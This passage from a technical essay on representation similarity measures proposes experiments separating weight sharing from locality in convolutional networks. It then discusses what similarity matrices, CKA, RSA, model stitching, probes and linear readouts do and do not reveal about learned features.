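| Scattered, separate | 196 pixels from all over the image | No | 313,600 |
| Fully connected | All 784 pixels | No | 1,254,400 |

The scattered networks use a fixed random division of the 784 pixels into four groups of 196. This is equivalent to scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way and then using a convolutional or locally connected network.

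Comparing the convolutional network with the locally connected one isolates weight sharing. Comparing the locally connected network with the scattered network without sharing isolates locality, because both have the same number of inputs per unit and the same number of weights. The scattered network with sharing shows whether sharing has the same effect without local patches.

Each network needs 20 runs. Every run uses new starting weights and a new sample of training images shared by all five networks. To test whether two architectures differ, one swaps their labels at random within each run. The whole set should be run with 100, 400 and 1,600 channels, using 250, 1,000 and 4,000 training images respectively, and under both standard and mean-field scaling at each size. This makes 600 runs in total, which is feasible for networks this small. The unit and weight counts in the table are for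 400 channels.

**Controls.** Several additional sets of runs address the other explanations:

- Fully connected networks with 100 and 400 units match the number of hidden weights in the convolutional and locally connected networks with 400 channels.
- A fully connected network trained on scrambled images should give the same results as one trained on normal images, apart from seed variation. If it doesn't, there is an error in the procedure.
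- Some locally connected networks start with copies of a convolutional network's filters at every position and the same output weights. Both then have exactly the same initial matrix.
- Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels show how much of the change comes from fitting any set of labels.

The main probe set is 2,000 unseen images, and a second set contains images from other classes. For each network, ΔK is the change in the similarity matrix during training, computed from flattened activations and divided by the size of the initial matrix. Regression then removes the part proportional to the initial matrix and the part that follows the class labels. The main result is the RSA correlation between the residuals of different networks, compared at equal training loss and again at equal test accuracy. Matrices computed from pooled activations can be reported separately.

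A further experiment tests directly for the effect of weight sharing. During training, a striped marker appears only in the upper-left patch of images from one class. In the probe images, the marker is in the lower-right patch. The convolutional network applies the filters that learned the marker there too, so training should change the similarity between marked images. In the locally connected network, the lower-right filters have never received the marker. A second marker that never appears in training would show how much similarity changes for unfamiliar patterns in general.

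If the remaining parts of ΔK agree as well between convolutional and locally connected networks as between two convolutional ones, there is no sign that weight sharing matters for natural images at these sizes. If the locally connected network also differs from the scattered network without sharing, locality is the likely cause. If the locally connected and scattered networks agree but both differ from the fully connected network, the cause is more likely to be the number of inputs per unit.

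## What do the matrices leave out about the learned features?

A controlled experiment can show that convolution affects how training changes the similarity matrix, but not which features either network learned. Very different features can produce the same matrix, and two networks can have different matrices even though they compute the same function. A simple feature can also dominate the matrix even when the output depends just as much on a harder feature that barely affects the matrix.

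### Equal matrices, different codes

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call the set of classes that activate a unit its code. They found three coding schemes in fully connected networks with mean-field scaling, and the activation function determined which one appeared:

- Linear units form an analog code, in which every unit responds to every class, but with different strengths.
- S-shaped units form a redundant code, in which large groups of units respond to the same classes.
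- Rectifiers form a sparse code, in which a few very active units each respond to one class and the rest carry little information about the task.

With 500 units and two classes, the similarity matrices looked much the same in all three cases.

Suppose a layer of N units has to separate classes A and B. In a sparse code, unit 1 has activation a on every input from class A, unit 2 has activation a on every input from class B, and all other activations are zero. In a redundant code, half of the units have activation b on class A and the other half have activation b on class B.

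| Pair of inputs | Sparse code | Redundant code |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | a²/N | b²/2 |
| Different classes | 0 | 0 |

The two matrices are equal up to a constant factor, so the cosine, CKA and RSA all give exactly 1. The matrices are identical if a = b√(N/2), which with 500 units means a is about 15.8 times b. This ratio is plausible, because in the theory for rectifiers the activations of the few active units grow as √N.

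The differences between the codes matter to anyone studying the units. Deleting unit 1 from the sparse layer removes class A entirely, whereas deleting one of the 250 units for class A from the redundant layer lowers that class's entries by only 0.4%.

The similarity matrix leaves out some differences between units that don't matter, such as which unit has which code. In a network with two hidden layers and S-shaped activation functions, the first-layer units kept exchanging codes during sampling, but the collection of codes stayed the same.

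All of these networks were fully connected, so we can't tell from the results which codes convolutional channels would form. The codes also seem to depend on the unusual weight penalty mentioned earlier, which varies with the size of the dataset. A comparison of architectures should at least use the same activation function and the same label values. In one network whose units had an S-shaped activation function, raising the target for the wrong classes from 0.1 to 0.5 changed the codes.

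Convolutional networks can also have similar matrices but different units. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, 20 with ordinary training and 20 with an extra loss that pushed hidden units to specialise in single digits. Both groups classified about 98.5% of digits correctly. Mean CKA between specialised and ordinary networks was 0.976, the same as between ordinary networks trained from different random seeds. Yet the specialised networks' units had much sharper preferences, and units for the same digit were more strongly connected.

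### Equal functions, different matrices

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study the reverse case in linear networks with one hidden layer. The output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ holds the hidden weights and W₂ the output weights. For any invertible matrix Q, one can make the replacements

W₁ → QW₁ and W₂ → W₂Q⁻¹

and the output stays the same for every input. If the columns of X are the inputs, the similarity matrix (without the division by N) changes from XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X to XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X. It is guaranteed to stay the same only if Q is a rotation or reflection.

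Rectifiers allow a simpler version of this. Suppose two units have activations (1, 3) on one input and (1, 0) on another, which gives a normalised similarity of 0.32. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 9 and dividing its outgoing weights by 9 doesn't affect the output, but the activations become (9, 3) and (9, 0), and their similarity rises to 0.95. *Contravariance Theory* proves that such changes can bring the linear CKA between two networks with the same function arbitrarily close to zero. It also proves that removing unequal scaling, duplicates and redundant features makes CKA perfect again for such pairs.

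Braun and colleagues divide the solutions that fit the training data into four types. "Size" in the table means the sum of squares.

| Type of solution | What it minimises | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing further | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the activations plus size of the output weights | Unique, set by the labels |
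| Minimum weight norm | Size of the hidden weights plus size of the output weights | Unique, set by the labels and inputs |

Only the last two types tie the representation to the function. For the first two, Braun and colleagues could arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the output. For the minimum representation norm, if no input is a weighted sum of the others, the similarity matrix is the square root of YᵀY, the similarity matrix of the labels.

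Noise in the weights favours the minimum representation norm. The activations multiply any error in the output weights, and the output weights multiply any error in the hidden weights, so the expected loss is lowest when the activations and output weights are both small. Noise in the inputs only favours a small overall map from input to output, which barely constrains the hidden layer. Good performance on new data doesn't determine the similarity matrix either.

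A nonlinear network's hidden activations can also change without changing its predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network of 1,024 rectifiers on handwritten digits, then changed its activations on 1,024 training images until the activations formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted label stayed the same for every training image.

These constructions show which matrices are possible, but not which ones training produces. Before the change, the digit network had learned a matrix with clear class structure, starting from small weights. Ordinary training often favours solutions with small weights, so it probably rarely produces an arbitrary matrix. A more practical worry is that two networks with the same function could have different matrices because they were regularised differently. Even the two minimum-norm types have different matrices unless the inputs are uncorrelated and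 have equal variance.

This can happen even if both architectures have the same weight penalty. A convolutional filter is used at every position but counted only once in the penalty, so enlarging the filter adds less to the penalty than enlarging the output weights at all the positions. With rectifiers and n equally important positions, minimising the penalty makes the squared activations √n times as large as in a locally connected network that computes the same function. With four positions, the entries of the similarity matrix double. A channel that affects the output from only one position isn't enlarged this way, so the penalty can change the pattern of the matrix as well as its scale.

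### Simple features take up most of the variance

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) trained fully connected networks to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and the output layer computed both from the last hidden layer in the same way. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only around 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

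CKA exaggerates this imbalance because it multiplies the eigenvalues of the two matrices, so a tenfold difference in variance in both networks becomes a hundredfold difference in weight. Suppose a network represents only these two features, with ten times as much variance for the easy one. Its CKA is 10/√101 ≈ 0.995 with a network that represents only the easy feature, and 1/√101 ≈ 0.10 with one that represents only the hard feature.

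Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA. Networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature had representations very similar to those of networks trained on the easy feature alone, and very different from those of networks trained on the hard feature alone. In some cases, the representations of two networks that computed the same hard features were less similar to each other than either was to those of a network that computed only easy features.

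The network used the hard feature even though it accounted for only a small share of the variance. Shifting the hidden activations along one feature's direction could reverse the network's answer for that feature on every input without affecting its answer for the other. Reversing the answer for the hard feature took a smaller shift.

Easy features take up more variance than hard ones partly because networks learn them first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still took up more variance. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in many ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the training data also took up less variance than equally difficult ones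 present in half of it.

Architecture can change which feature dominates a network's representations. Lampinen and colleagues found that, on artificial images of single objects, convolutional networks without residual connections represented colour most strongly, whereas ResNets represented shape most strongly, although both learned colour more easily. This difference largely disappeared in a task with three objects. They didn't train fully connected and convolutional networks on the same task, so the study doesn't show which of the two has the stronger bias.

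A difference in the matrices of two architectures could therefore mean that both learned the same features but emphasized them differently. That would still be a real difference, since the researchers found that new classifiers trained on the hidden layer relied mostly on the easy feature when either feature could predict the label well. To test whether the networks differ only in emphasis, one can measure how much variance each known feature explains in each network, then remove the feature that explains the most and compare the matrices again.

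### Matching individual units

The most direct way to compare features is to look for corresponding units. In *Convergent Learning*, Li and colleagues used two methods to match units across four networks that differed only in their random initialization. The first paired each unit with its most correlated partner, even if several units shared that partner. The second gave each unit a different partner.

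In the first layer, the correlations between best partners ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3. So the networks shared many features, but each had some that the other lacked. One-to-one matching often gave much worse partners than matching that let units share a partner. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for faces where another uses five, which leaves one of the six without a good partner. For the same reason, one-to-one matching would distinguish the sparse code from the redundant one. Only two units in each layer could form a good pair, although every active unit has a perfect partner if sharing is allowed.

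Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, match groups of units instead. Two groups match if weighted sums of the units in each group can reproduce every unit in the other within a set error. The score is the share of all units that belong to the largest matching groups. Between copies of VGG networks and ResNets with different random starts, this share was very low for most convolutional layers, and in deep networks it was almost zero. It was higher near the input and sometimes near the output.

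This result can be compatible with CKA's success at matching layers because CKA can be high if the directions with the most variance agree, while Wang and colleagues require an accurate reconstruction of each unit, however little it contributes to the variance. They leave open whether the networks really learn different representations or this criterion is the wrong one.

When comparing a fully connected network with a convolutional one, each channel at each position in the convolutional network should count as a separate unit, so that every unit in both networks gives one number per image. If the fully connected network has learned something like weight sharing, several of its units should match the same channel at different positions, which the similarity matrix can't show. A seed baseline is essential here because even copies of the same network trained from different seeds get low scores.

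### Stitching and probes

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's features. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, take the lower layers r of one trained network and the upper layers of another network A, freeze both, and train a simple layer s between them. The stitching penalty is

min_s Loss(A_upper ∘ s ∘ r) − Loss(A)

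where ∘ means that the output of one part becomes the input of the next. A penalty near zero means that r can replace the lower layers of A.

Stitching together copies of a network trained from different random starts raised the error by at most 3 percentage points, although CKA between such copies varied and could be as low as 0. Stitching a network trained with labels to one trained without them raised the error by at most 5 points, while their CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Lower layers trained on more data could even improve the other network, which CKA can't show because it gives the same score in both directions. Irrelevant units can lower CKA but affect stitching less, because the stitching layer can filter them out.

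High accuracy after stitching doesn't prove that the features are similar, though. The stitching layer might do some of the computation itself, so Bansal and colleagues checked that accuracy fell sharply when the lower layers were untrained. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* reports that a stitching layer trained to reduce the final error can also produce activations unlike any that the upper layers normally receive. A safer method is to train it to reproduce the activations of the layer it replaces.

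Stitching fully connected and convolutional layers together is harder because their shapes differ. *Model Stitching* (2023) extends the method to layers of different shapes and architectures, and finds that high accuracy can mislead. Bansal and colleagues use a small stitching layer that applies the same weights at every position, but a fully connected layer has no positions. A general linear map between two layers of 1,600 units has 2.56 million weights, enough to learn a good deal on its own, so an untrained fully connected layer, stitched in the same way, is an essential control. The converted networks of d'Ascoli and colleagues avoid the problem because their units still correspond to those of the convolutional network, so one could swap their layers without a stitching layer.

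In a network with one hidden layer and one output, stitching reduces to a linear probe, a simpler method that directly trains a weighted sum of the hidden units to predict a chosen property of the input. Only the output weights lie above the hidden layer, so a trainable linear map followed by those weights can produce any such sum.

Probes can test for a particular feature regardless of its variance. In the proposed experiment with a striped marker, for example, one could train a probe to detect the marker in the lower-right patch, where it never appeared during the network's training, and count how many labelled images the probe needs. If weight sharing carries the learned feature to new positions, a probe on the convolutional layer should need fewer images than one on the locally connected layer.

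Untrained networks are an important control for probes too. Lampinen and colleagues found that a probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Bansal and colleagues also point out that probe accuracy understates the usefulness of early layers, whose features may be useful only after further nonlinear processing. A probe shows only that information is present. Testing whether the network uses that information requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes, as Lampinen and colleagues did.

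### Looking at the filters

Looking at the weights may be enough for the first hidden layer. Each fully connected unit has one weight per pixel, so one can plot its weights as an image and measure how localised they are, as Ingrosso and Goldt did. To test for weight sharing, one can shift each unit's weights across the image and check whether they closely match another unit's weights at some shift. A fully connected network that passes both tests has learned local features and copied them across positions, whatever its similarity matrix looks like.

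Weights in deeper layers don't apply directly to pixels, so Li and colleagues instead showed the image patch that most activated each unit. The best-matched units in two networks responded to nearly the same patterns. This method makes differences easy to see, but a unit's strongest response may be a poor guide to what it does on ordinary images.

### What a linear readout can extract

Some of these criticisms are weaker when the next stage of a network computes weighted sums of the hidden units and large weights are penalized, because the similarity matrix then determines what that stage can extract.

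Let R again be the table of activations, and let z be a list of target values. Ridge regression chooses weights w that minimise

‖z − Rw‖² + r‖w‖²

where r sets the cost of large weights. The solution is w = Rᵀ(RRᵀ + rI)⁻¹z, so the predictions are

Rw = G(G + rI)⁻¹z, where G = RRᵀ

G is the similarity matrix multiplied by the number of units, so these predictions depend on the hidden layer only through that matrix and the number of units. A prediction for a new input depends only on the inner products of its activations with those of the training inputs. Rotating the activations doesn't change the predictions, because an opposite rotation of the weights restores the output and leaves their norm unchanged. Stretching one unit's activations changes both the weight norm needed for the same output and the similarity matrix.

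For example, let N = 500, b = 1 and a = 15.8, so that the sparse and redundant codes have equal matrices, and suppose the readout should be 1 for class A and 0 for class B. The sparse code needs one weight of 1/15.8 ≈ 0.063, while the redundant code needs 250 weights of 0.004. The sum of squared weights is 0.004 in both cases.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) use a similar argument to explain CKA in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They choose weights that maximise the inner product of the readout and the target z, minus a penalty on the squared weights. For two networks with centred similarity matrices K and L, the readouts are then proportional to Kz and Lz, and their inner product is proportional to zᵀKLz. Averaged over random targets whose values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this becomes proportional to ⟨K, L⟩, the numerator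 of CKA. So CKA measures how well the two networks' readouts agree on average over such targets.

This helps explain why Bo and colleagues found that CKA and Procrustes agreed well with behaviour, since they measured behaviour with linear classifiers trained on the hidden layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows theoretically that the alignment between two networks' kernels can also bound the error after stitching.

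The defence applies to the whole matrix, but not to every score computed from it. In the earlier four-input example, a target that separates {1, 2} from {3, 4} matches the grouping in K but not the one in L, so its eigenvalue is 1.4 in K and only 0.2 in L. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.2 (on the scale of these matrices) recovers 1.4/1.6 ≈ 88% of the target from the first network and 0.2/0.4 = 50% from the second. The CKA of 0.29 doesn't show this difference because it averages over all targets. For a specific question, such as whether two architectures represent a hard feature equally well, choosing the target and comparing the readouts directly is better.

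The argument also depends on how the readout's weights are penalized. If the penalty is the sum of their absolute values, which favours using few units, it is 0.063 for the sparse code and almost 16 times larger, at 1, for the redundant code, even though the matrices are still identical.

For convolutional networks, the main limitation is that the matrix doesn't show whether the next layer can use the features. The defence works for the one-hidden-layer networks of Aiudi and colleagues, whose output has a separate weight for every channel and position. Another convolutional layer, however, would combine only nearby positions and use the same weights everywhere. Scrambling the hidden units across positions could make the features useless to that layer without changing the flattened matrix.

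The matrix also does not show which readout the network has learned. Output weights can align without any change in the hidden similarities, as the renormalised kernel illustrates.

Finally, the matrix covers only the probe inputs. Bertram and colleagues' two groups of digit networks had equal CKA scores on their test of similarity, but the ordinary networks classified 31.8% of strongly blurred digits correctly and the specialised ones 28.2%. We can't infer from a matrix computed on sharp digits what a readout would extract from blurred ones.
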